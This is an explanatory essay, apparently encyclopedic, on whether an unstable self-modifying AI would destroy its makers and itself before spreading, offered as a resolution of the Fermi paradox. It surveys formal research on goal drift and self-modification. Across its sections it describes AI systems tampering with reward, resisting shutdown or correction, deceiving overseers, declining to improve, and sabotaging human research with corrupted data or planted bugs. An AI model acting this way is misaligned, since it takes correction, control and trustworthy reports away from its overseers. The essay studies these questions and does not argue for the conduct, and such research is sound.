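# Whether an Unstable Self-Modifying AI Would Destroy Itself Before It Could Spread

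## What the argument claims and where it came from

A self-modifying AI changes its own code, weights, memory or goals, or builds the successor that replaces it. Any such change can introduce a mistake in its goals or abilities. Suppose a badly built AI grows less stable each time it rewrites itself, until it breaks down. It may fail while it is still weak, or it may last long enough to acquire weapons and ruin the civilization that built it, then fail before it can leave the planet. How much damage it could do before failing matters both for judging the danger of a defective AI and for explaining why astronomers see no trace of alien civilizations.

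Writers on the subject use "unstable" for several conditions that can occur separately. One is value drift, a change in a system's goals that its earlier version would not have endorsed. A system can drift a long way without losing any skill. Another is loss of competence, which can happen while the system's goals stay fixed. A third is ceasing to exist, for instance because the system destroys the computers it runs on. A system crashes when it can no longer act effectively or improve itself, whether it halts, breaks or destroys what it runs on. It settles if it reaches goals that it then protects from further change.

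### The Fermi paradox and hostile AI

Raiden (2016) put the argument forward in *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The Fermi paradox is that nobody has found a sign of an alien civilization, although the Galaxy seems to have had ample time to produce some. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites an estimate that the median alien civilization, if any exist, would be about 1.7 billion years old.

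Over such spans, distance is a weak explanation, because a civilization could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star system, copies itself from local material and sends the copies on. Ellery reviews simulations that put an upper limit of around 1,000 on the number of exploration probes now in the Galaxy, if each lasts a million years. These simulations leave out probes that reproduce, which could fill the Galaxy quickly and completely and outlast the species that launched them.

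The forum discussion takes for granted the economist Robin Hanson's version of the puzzle. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through the first reproducing molecules, complex cells and tool-using animals, to a "colonization explosion" that spreads at near the speed of light. Humanity is at the eighth step. Nothing in the observable past seems to have completed the ninth, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. The Great Filter is whatever keeps almost all matter from becoming a civilization that visibly spreads through space. If the hard step was an early one, such as the origin of life, the empty sky is no reason to fear for humanity's future. Humanity's prospects are poor if the hard step still lies ahead, and Hanson advised taking seriously any disaster that might permanently end the chance of expansion, such as nuclear war or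 ecological collapse.

The usual objection to hostile AI as a filter that lies ahead is that it would spread. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a LessWrong post of December 2012 whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", developed this point from a passing remark of Hanson's that a disaster of this kind should be visible. An AI that kills its makers and then uses the surrounding stars for its own purposes is itself expanding, lasting life, so it would replace the civilization it destroyed. The post concluded that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should believe that hostile AI is the main danger, and vice versa. One commenter described the view as standard at the Singularity Institute, the organisation then most closely associated with warnings about such AI.

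A commenter under *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* pointed out a gap in the reply. AI could still account for the silence if, every time, it either killed its makers and then itself or chose not to expand. Raiden's post tries to explain why it might do the first.

Others have tried to explain the missing machines differently. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that machines never become more than tools and stop working once a shrinking population of makers dies out. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues the opposite, that once a civilization has AI and autonomous industry, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least some quiet probes or archives. Anders Sandberg, summarising joint work in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, holds that the paradox arises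 only for people who are overconfident about the numbers used to estimate alien life, and that a realistic treatment of the uncertainty leaves a large probability of little or no alien life. If Sandberg is right, AI is not needed to explain the silence, though the question of what an unstable AI could do to its makers would remain.

### The reasoning of the post

Raiden starts from the idea that an AI can have defects other than wrong goals, and gives three examples. The first is an AI whose utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, changes whenever the AI inspects it. The second is an AI that fails when it learns more about the world, because its goals refer to things that are no longer part of its improved understanding. Forum writers call this an ontological crisis. The third is an AI whose utility function contradicts itself.

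Raiden supposes that most AIs with such faults would crash or "flop around" without achieving anything. A small number would "foom", the forum's word for rapid, runaway self-improvement, and become stable in the process. Developers want a stable AI, so they keep repairing the failures and moving their designs closer to stability. Along the way, they may produce intermediate designs that can improve themselves a great deal without ever becoming fully stable. Such an AI might become very powerful and still destroy both itself and the civilization that made it.

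Raiden argues that a seriously defective AI could still become powerful because humans did, using general reasoning despite serious flaws. The comparison shows that power and faulty reasoning can coexist, but the argument needs more than that, since humans did not gain their power by rewriting their own brains and have not destroyed themselves. The middle region is also more an illustration than a finding. Whether developers would have to cross it or could skip it depends on how wide it is, and Raiden gives no reason to think it is wide.

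The idea appeals to Raiden because a filter has to stop nearly every civilization, and AI could do that. Nuclear war might not, since some civilizations might never threaten themselves with nuclear weapons. Any advancing civilization would probably develop AI, however, and AI is hard to get right even if its makers behave well. Raiden adds that most of the destroyed civilizations probably believed they had solved the problem when they switched the AI on.

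Others had already suggested that advanced AI might stop by itself. *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?* (Eubanks, 2012) raised the question with a story about an asteroid-mining robot that has full access to its own designs and keeps upgrading itself because internal rewards drive it to. Alexey Turchin, who writes on risks of human extinction, discussed several ways an AI might halt in *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels*, first presented in 2015. He credited a Russian-language blog, hitthelimit, with the proposal that every sufficiently complex AI halts and that this may explain the Fermi paradox. In Turchin's simplified version, a self-improving AI becomes able to carry out any set of goals in a finite time, does so, and stops. He also suggested that an AI with access to the source code of its goals might see that they are arbitrary and simplify them to nothing. In both cases the AI stops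 because it has become so capable, whereas Raiden's AI fails because it was faulty from the start, and it destroys its makers too.

### The reply about order

As first published, the post contained no claim that instability grows over time, and none about which technologies come first. Both came out in the comments, after Turchin objected that an AI might launch simple, unchanging probes before it crashed. Raiden gave three possible answers:

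1. AIs do not build such probes, because most goals do not call for them and the AI leads the expansion itself.
2. AIs crash before they can build them.
3. Any probe good enough to colonize the universe would need so much intelligence that it would risk the same failure as its parent.

The suggestion that the AI leads its own expansion does not help by itself, because nobody sees an expanding AI. Raiden emphasized the other two suggestions.

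Raiden's argument that AIs crash first depends on the order in which an AI gains abilities. Raiden placed self-improving systems that correct their own errors inside an "attractor zone", where they return to stability after small disturbances. An AI outside the zone would "probably" become more unstable with each modification. Modification also makes it more powerful, so its power and its chance of destroying itself rise together. Interstellar probes require very advanced technology, and Raiden expected an increasingly "insane" AI to get destructive nanotechnology (machines that work at the scale of molecules) and nuclear weapons well before it could build a working probe. In a further comment, Raiden pointed out that the probe would also have to leave the solar system fast enough to escape the AI's "crash radius", the region the AI devastates when it destroys itself.

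### Two claims and one timeline

The exchange contains two predictions about unstable AI, with very different consequences. The early-crash claim is that an unstable AI crashes before it gains destructive technology, the means to ruin a civilization, and so does little harm. Raiden expects this of most faulty AIs. The late-crash claim is that an unstable AI gains destructive technology but crashes before it gains expansive technology, the means to spread beyond its home planet and continue without it. Raiden expects this of the few that grow powerful without becoming stable.

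The order of three events distinguishes the claims: the crash, the arrival of destructive technology and the arrival of expansive technology. If destructive technology arrives before expansive technology, the crash can come before both, between them or after both.

| Order of events | What happens | Which claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| crash → destructive technology → expansive technology | The AI fails while it is weak, and its makers survive | Early-crash claim |
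| destructive technology → crash → expansive technology | The AI can ruin its makers, then fails on the home planet | Late-crash claim |
| destructive technology → expansive technology → crash | Probes can leave before the AI fails, and its failure no longer stops the spread | Neither |

An AI that settles has no crash point at all, and it belongs with the cases that can spread.

The line measures progress in the AI's own development, not calendar time. If each modification adds instability, the risk depends on how many modifications separate the weapons from the probes. An AI that rewrote itself ten times between the two would have ten chances to go wrong. If it already had the abilities it needed and only spent a century building, self-modification would add no risk during that time. Destructive technology arrives when the AI can use it, whether it invents a weapon or seizes one that its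 makers have already built. The late-crash outcome is a catastrophe only if the AI uses that technology, or loses control of it, on a scale that its makers cannot recover from.

The early-crash claim cannot explain an empty sky, because a harmless failure leaves the makers alive to try again. In Raiden's account, developers fix what broke, and the next version lasts longer. Repeated early crashes could therefore lead to systems that crash later, closer to the stage when destructive technology is already available, and the early-crash claim would be reassuring only until somebody built a longer-lasting system.

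A related scholarly argument also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI arrives before a civilization can settle other planets, so a single AI disaster can end it. He infers that technical civilizations last only about 100 to 200 years. The Drake equation is the standard formula for the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. With optimistic values for its other terms, that number is about a hundredth of the lifetime in years, so there would be only one or two such civilizations at any moment.

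Garrett's model does not include value drift. In one of his scenarios, AI in weapons systems sets off a nuclear war that destroys both the AI and its makers, which produces silence without any self-modification. In another, a superintelligent AI that no longer needs its makers releases a lethal virus. Garrett also notes that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel, so the second scenario faces the old objection that the surviving AI should be visible. One possible answer is that the AI becomes increasingly unstable and destroys itself.

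### What would have to be true

The argument comes from an informal forum exchange. Raiden's post runs to a few paragraphs and drew 24 comments and a score of 3. Raiden offered no model or data and used "may" and "probably" throughout. The argument therefore rests on four premises that need support from elsewhere.

1. Drift accumulates. Successive modifications must, on balance, leave the system further from stability, with later changes failing to repair earlier ones. Raiden asserts this only for systems outside the self-correcting zone and does not say how large that zone is. Formal models of drift can test the premise.

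2. Drift ends in a crash. An AI whose goals have changed may be as competent as before, and it may guard its new goals and its hardware carefully. Raiden moves from "unstable" to "insane" to self-destruction without stating what links them. Something must connect the change in goals to a loss of ability or to the destruction of the system.

3. Weapons come first. Destructive technology must come within the AI's reach before expansive technology does, and the interval must be long enough for a crash to fall inside it. If an AI passes from one to the other in a couple of steps, the late-crash outcome requires a coincidence.

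4. Nearly every case goes the same way. Only the explanation of the Fermi paradox needs this; a single civilization has reason to worry if the other three hold for its own AI. Turchin put the number of AIs that might have arisen in the observable past at 100,000, for the sake of argument, and Raiden replied that it would be no great surprise if none of them had launched a successful probe. That is a strong statement. For even odds that 100,000 independent AIs all fail, each one's chance of success must be below about 1 in 144,000. Raiden's defence was that unstable AIs of different designs might converge on similar behaviour, so that their failures would not be independent. Other commenters doubted the start of the story. One, kithpendragon, objected that the claim that every civilization develops AI rests on a sample of one, and another, James Miller, thought that a species which feared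 AI might decline to build it. Raiden answered Miller with a persuasive proof of safety that contains a well-hidden flaw, which would lead even cautious civilizations to go ahead.

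## Formal results on whether self-modification degrades an agent's goals

Raiden's first premise was that a faulty AI tends to become less stable with each change it makes to itself. The best-known earlier argument about self-modification is that an agent with any goal has a reason to keep it, which counts against this premise. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them, including a tendency to improve itself. In a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained why such an AI would be careful when changing itself. A more efficient algorithm helps the system for the rest of its existence, but a slight change of goals harms its present aims for just as long. An agent that loves books would do very badly by its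 own standards if a stray change left it wanting to burn them. An agent should therefore study itself closely before it changes anything.

Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to his claim that agents protect their goals. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save memory if it never expected to use that part. It might also give itself a desire for revenge and let a rival see it, because a credible threat deters attack. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds changes that an agent accepts under duress. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might accept altered goals to escape destruction. In each case the agent approves the change based on the goals it has at the time, so none of these changes is value drift.

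### The theorem for perfectly rational agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each time step in their model, the agent acts on the world and picks the policy, the rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. In a variant, it picks its next utility function instead. Each step yields between 0 and 1 units of utility, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a unit of utility ten steps away counts for about a third of a unit now.

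How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. They imagine a chess-playing AI that exploits a bug in its text interface to give itself the maximum score forever, and then only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but predicts it as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions. It is indifferent between self-modifications, so it may make a ruinous one by chance. A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but correctly predicts how its modified successor will behave.

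According to the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts does exactly as well by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would choose worse in some situation that could arise. Adopting that successor would lower the expected score compared with keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent does not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but only in ways that serve its original goals equally well. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a weaker version, for agents that change themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way.

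The goals of a perfectly rational agent of this kind do not drift, however often it rewrites itself. It protects a badly chosen goal just as firmly, and it will resist designers who try to correct that goal. For Raiden's argument, this means that drift can start only if the agent evaluates changes in the wrong way or is not good enough at finding the best action.

### What happens when the agent is slightly imperfect

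No real system always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but dropped the assumption that the agent is perfect. They asked how much future utility, measured by its original goals, an agent could lose after running and modifying itself for some time. They studied four imperfections and found that only one of them can get worse.

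| Imperfection | What is wrong | Greatest possible loss | Loss with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | The agent's plan is worth up to ε less than the best plan | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 by step 67 |
| Wrong goals | Its utility function is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | Its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | About 1.65 at every step |
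| Wrong patience | It discounts the future more steeply than it should | Depends only on the correct and incorrect discount factors | The same at every step |

Here t is the step number, ε (epsilon) is the size of the imperfection, and γ is the discount factor. The most utility any agent can expect from a given step onward is 1/(1−γ), the sum of 1 + γ + γ² and so on, so the loss cannot exceed this amount. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities.

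The growth in the first row comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent's whole plan, including every successor it will adopt, falls short of the best plan by at most ε. A loss of size δ that the agent suffers from step t onward counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at step 1. That product cannot exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows with t. The loss cannot grow this way for an agent that keeps one policy throughout, because Tětek and colleagues require that policy to be within ε of the best in every situation it meets.

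With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the ceiling is 10 and the bound on the agent's loss starts at a thousandth of that. The bound grows tenfold about every 22 steps and reaches the ceiling at about step 67. With γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100 and the bound reaches it at about step 918. Making the agent more accurate delays this surprisingly little. With γ = 0.9 and ε reduced ten-thousandfold to one millionth, the bound still reaches the ceiling at about step 154.

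Tětek and colleagues show with a simple example that an agent can come close to this bound. One action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. The agent replaces each policy with the next in a fixed sequence, where policies take the good action up to a certain point and the bad one after it. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent can behave perfectly for 66 steps and earn nothing from then on. Measured from step 1, the later failure reduces total discounted reward by less than 0.01, so the initial agent counts as nearly perfect.

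The example only partly supports Raiden. It shows that being close to perfect gives no lasting protection, and that a long record of good behaviour does not rule out a disastrous successor. But small errors do not accumulate in the example, where nothing goes wrong for 66 steps before the agent fails completely. The theorem shows that a slightly careless agent could adopt a ruinous successor, which is weaker than Raiden's claim that each modification probably pushes a faulty agent further from stability.

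Errors of knowledge have a different effect because an agent with mistaken goals, beliefs or patience may still choose perfectly by its own standard. In that case, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that it will not adopt a successor that does worse by that mistaken standard. It therefore keeps the mistake unchanged, and the possible loss is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. That loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99, a one per cent error in beliefs allows a loss of up to about 99.5 out of 100 from the first step, and Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is within a factor of two of the largest loss that can occur. If such an agent also chooses imperfectly, it can deteriorate over time like any other imperfect chooser.

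Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that they do not expect every such agent to perform so badly. Their agent can make any change to itself at any step, and nobody outside corrects it, so the model leaves out anyone like Raiden's developers, who repair each failure. They suspect, though, that a limited power to self-modify could add up to an almost unlimited one over a long time. The agent also has no explicit knowledge of its own fallibility, and they leave open whether such knowledge would make it more reluctant to change itself. The deterioration matters only to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does. Anyone who discounts exactly as the agent does loses at most ε in total. Tětek and colleagues think designers would often care more about the distant future than their agent, having built in a discount factor only because planning far ahead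 takes too much computation.

### Faults in the goals themselves

Raiden was thinking more of agents with broken goals than of slightly careless ones. One of Raiden's examples was the ontological crisis, which de Blanc (2011) studied in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* as a problem of replacing one model of the world with another. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined. The agent now has a more accurate model of the world but no longer knows which states to prefer.

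De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. He looks for a mapping between the states of the two models under which each reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched the two right-hand ends with each other and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions, so the agent would still want to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

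This is the closest of Raiden's faults to a breakdown, because de Blanc holds that the agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals. He does not work out what an agent would do if it failed. It might stop acting, or it might settle on a poor translation of its goals and pursue that competently, in which case its values would drift but it would lose no skill. De Blanc points out that people also revise their picture of the world, and they usually carry on acting.

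Contradictory goals do an agent more obvious harm. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles. Such preferences can use up all of an agent's resources, and a rival can exploit them by offering bets that the agent willingly accepts and is certain to lose. But Omohundro expected self-modification to fix this problem. Evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting, whereas an AI that examines its own design can look for every weakness in advance and has an incentive to remove those that take few resources to fix. The argument is informal and leaves open which of the three preferences the agent should give up. If it is right, though, an AI's goals become less contradictory as it modifies itself, which is the opposite of what Raiden expected.

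Raiden's remaining example was a utility function that changes whenever the AI inspects it. Researchers have studied a related fault in more detail, in which an AI interferes with the mechanism that measures its performance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes altering the program that computes the reward from feeding that program false information. For example, a self-driving car would feed it false information if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appeared to have arrived. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule this out, since the car's utility function stays the same and only its observations are false.

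*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes four idealised agents, each given a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward for ever. It does this once its confidence that it has such a box exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum is 1. If r is one half, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a fixed goal fakes the observations that signal success, and an agent that seeks to make correct predictions feeds itself predictable observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns little from observations it has made up.

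Ring and Orseau considered agents whose program the environment can alter or delete, and concluded that a reward-seeking agent would protect itself even while deluded. It receives the maximum reward only while its code is intact, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It also keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they have to replace real observations with false ones, which cuts them off from that information. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Much of this rests on informal argument, and they show the match with a survival agent only for a simplified case in which the only alternative to the agent's own program is a simpleton that earns no reward.

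*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same logic to reach a more alarming conclusion, that an AI that foresees a chance to tamper with its reward has reason to preserve itself, deceive its overseers and gain enough power to keep the reward at its maximum indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which the agent is so satisfied with its altered goals that it does not care whether anyone shuts it down. Only the milder outcome would support the early-crash claim, and Everitt and colleagues did not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

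### Testing a change before adopting it

An AI that understood these dangers could test each proposed change first. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied such tests in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Their "gate" is an automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version. They proved that if the versions can be arbitrary programs, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

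The proof uses a program designed to defeat the gate. The existing version gives the wrong answer to its task. The new version runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the existing one or rejects an improvement. Adding randomness does not help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. It also does not help to require only that the gate pick some improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one.

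An AI can still avoid harmful changes if it accepts slower progress or declines to modify itself at all. A gate that rejects every change never admits a bad one. A more useful gate accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Such a gate accepts no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

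In practice, developers limit how long a test may run and how many proposals it covers. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can then identify improvements correctly, but only in the score it measures within the time limit. In a ten-task version of their example, the first program solves every task, but too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next program solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and gets one wrong. The gate accepts it because its measured score has risen to 1, although its true score has fallen to 9. After five such changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. With 2k tasks, k such changes raise the measured score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k.

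This is the closest formal match to Raiden's premise that damage accumulates. Every accepted change does a little harm, even with no adversary and a gate that works correctly. Moser and colleagues built the sequence to show that such a decline is possible, and they do not claim that it is typical. A later test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline. The decline also has a floor, which matters more for the crash claims. A program really solves every task it solves within the time limit, so its true score can never be lower than its measured score, and the gate accepts only changes that raise the measured score. In the ten-task example, the true score can therefore never fall below 5 after the fifth change. A test that an AI could pass without really doing the tasks would provide no such floor.

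### The missing step from lost goals to a crash

The theorems about drifting agents measure performance by the agent's original goals. In the example of Tětek and colleagues, the agent loses everything from step 67 onward, but the mathematics is the same whether the machine has stopped working or is working skilfully towards something else. The "bad" action is bad only by the original utility function. A successor that perfectly optimized the opposite utility function would choose it every time.

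Physical self-damage comes up only with the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, which might wreck its own circuitry because it does not realise that the damage would change how it acts later. They compare this to a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An AI that has deliberately rewritten itself many times is unlikely to be so unaware. An AI that understands it can change itself would still have reason to protect its hardware after its goals drifted. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it would then play no more chess, and it would resist for the same reason if its goal had drifted to checkers. To support either crash claim, a formal model would have to show that modifications wear down an agent's ability to pursue any goal, including those it has drifted into, and none of these papers contains such a result.

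## Whether a drifting system crashes, refuses to change or settles

No theorem links losing goals to crashing, so any link would have to come from rewriting software, which can damage a system whatever its goals are. Drift can also end without a crash if the AI stops modifying itself because the next version might not share its goals, or if it reaches goals that it then protects.

### How rewriting could break a system

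Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* gives a long list of ways an advanced AI might halt. Many are ordinary computer faults on a large scale. The decay of one atom could flip a bit in the description of the AI's goals. A mistake by the first programmers could have no effect until much later. An AI that often rewrites its code has more chances to introduce new bugs. It may also have to restart before a change takes effect, and it could lose control of its surroundings while it is off. Other failures come from conflict between parts of the AI. According to the paper, Eurisko, an early self-improving program, failed because a rule kept copying itself.

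Turchin and Denkenberger also describe "philosophical landmines", ideas that might make an AI halt, loop forever or become dangerous. One is Turchin's earlier idea that an AI might see its goals as arbitrary, which they now support with David Hume's argument that no observed fact can justify a goal. Another is that an infinite universe has the same total value whatever the AI does. They think this kind of halt is especially likely in a design that can modify its goals, which would put a drifting system at more risk than a stable one. But it is hard to see why such a conclusion would stop a machine. An AI that ranks outcomes with a utility function can go on ranking them after it learns that the function has no deeper justification, and people who have accepted Hume's argument since he published it in 1739 have mostly carried on with their lives.

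*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) describes a more mechanical danger. A program can crash if it rewrites the part of its code that it is executing. The AI can avoid this by editing a copy, testing it and switching over, but then two AIs of similar power exist and one must be shut down. The new version may resist a shutdown, or the old one may refuse to be replaced. Only the first danger clearly supports the crash claims, because a fight between versions leaves one of them running unless they wreck their shared hardware.

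Testing also gets harder as the AI becomes more complex. The number of states a program can be in rises exponentially with the number of its variables, so Turchin expects the AI either to spend exponentially more effort on tests or to accumulate more bugs with each round of improvement. Even confirming that a new version of a chess program plays 1 per cent better takes more than 10,000 games against the old one, or about a day on a home computer.

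*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) warns about bugs that do no harm at first. Tests rarely catch them, so they pass from version to version and build on each other, as mutations do in living things. Eventually the system may malfunction, break down completely or misjudge the quality of its successors. Misjudgment is the most troubling of these, because the system could approve a worse version that is also worse at judging its successors. Yampolskiy adds that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. An AI that could analyse itself completely at the start might lose that ability as it improved.

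Much of this shows only that more rewriting means more total risk, which would be true even if every change carried the same small chance of disaster. Raiden made the stronger claim that each change leaves the system less stable. The accumulating bugs that Yampolskiy describes and the testing burden that Turchin describes support that claim, but most of the other hazards do not.

Lineages of living things have lasted for billions of years despite mutations, because natural selection removes most of the harmful ones. An AI that tests its versions and discards the failures is doing something similar. To destroy such an AI, accumulating bugs would have to stay harmless long enough to spread through the whole system, then fail together before any test or backup could catch them. That could happen, but Yampolskiy does not estimate how often.

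### Reaching a limit without breaking

Yampolskiy's paper is mainly about whether self-improvement can go on indefinitely, and he gives many reasons why it might not. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Some problems, such as the game of checkers, have a perfect solution that nobody can improve on. Returns may also shrink. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, might make itself 20 per cent faster when a programmer first applies it to its own code, 3 per cent faster the next time, and soon no faster at all. He also reports a proof by Matthew Mahoney that the information content of a program that keeps rewriting itself grows at most logarithmically with the number of rewrites.

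One of his arguments would rule out intentional self-improvement. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then modifies itself and solves it. The modification was part of the program's own activity, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But this shows only that a program which will eventually turn itself into a good problem-solver counts as one from the start. The later version may still solve in a second a problem that the earlier one would have needed a year of rewriting to solve.

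An AI that runs into such a limit has neither halted nor broken, and it keeps the abilities it already has. If the limit let it build weapons but not probes, it could ruin its makers but would never leave home. Limits on self-improvement are therefore another way to reach the outcome Raiden describes, without instability, but they do not support the claim that the AI destroys itself.

Turchin and Denkenberger call halting at a late stage unlikely. They hope that a superhuman AI would design a good way to recover from most bugs, such as a "safe mode". They include the risk because if one AI ran the world and stopped, the infrastructure, medical implants and defences that depended on it would stop too. Its military drones might carry on without supervision and start wars. A crash could therefore do this damage even if the AI had never meant any harm, provided that its makers had come to depend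 on it.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Most writers on AI risk expect an AI to improve itself as soon as it can. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual reason, that greater intelligence helps with almost any aim, and adds that people may not like what the AI considers an improvement.

The law professor Salib (2024) takes the opposite view in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People have three reasons to fear a more capable AI: high ability is compatible with any goal, power is useful for almost every goal, and nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). Salib argues that all three apply equally to an AI considering building a better one.

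He imagines an AI trained with a reward for every paper clip it made. It made them by bending metal, and it came to value the bending itself. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement by the standard of the reward, but to the original AI it is a dangerous rival that will take metal away from bending. The original could copy the reward into its successor because the reward is readable code. Its own learned goal is spread across billions of numbers that it cannot interpret, so it has no way to copy only that goal. The same thing could happen if the AI retrained itself instead of building a successor.

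Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

According to Salib, whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved AI might have different goals, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals.

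| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, as Salib first rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low |
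| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects an AI to see the risk in self-improvement first, learn to improve itself next and learn to align its successors last, because easier abilities should appear before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expert knowledge of AI research. Alignment is harder still, because few of the possible powerful AIs are aligned. Salib predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than he thinks, the abilities would become likely to appear in some of the dangerous orders, but people would probably solve alignment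 soon as well.

The argument covers only an AI that decides for itself whether to improve. Salib concedes in a note that people might build narrow AI tools with no awareness of their own goals and use them to improve other AI, which he calls a serious danger. People might also push AI beyond human ability without any help from it. Salib points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, could readily explain the danger of self-improvement, but a system that can explain an argument may not act on it. People understand the argument too and continue to build more capable AI. Salib blames their rivalry and suggests that AIs might cooperate better, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. AIs that refuse to improve themselves could still do harm, since they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs.

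Designers could try to build in a refusal to change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an AI that helps to develop a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantees, including the rule about its own successors. In principle, every later generation would then inherit the rule. The paper warns that this would probably be extremely hard to achieve, since developers cannot yet steer even one generation of AI reliably. It would also probably mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change the AI's goals, an ability that many researchers regard as a safeguard against accidents.

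### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

To be certain that its successor was safe, an AI might require a mathematical proof. A result in logic called Löb's theorem makes such a proof difficult to get. Under the theorem, a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove the sentence "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" only if it can prove S itself.

A system that could prove "if there is a proof that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1" could also prove that 0 equals 1, which would make it inconsistent and so worthless. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true.

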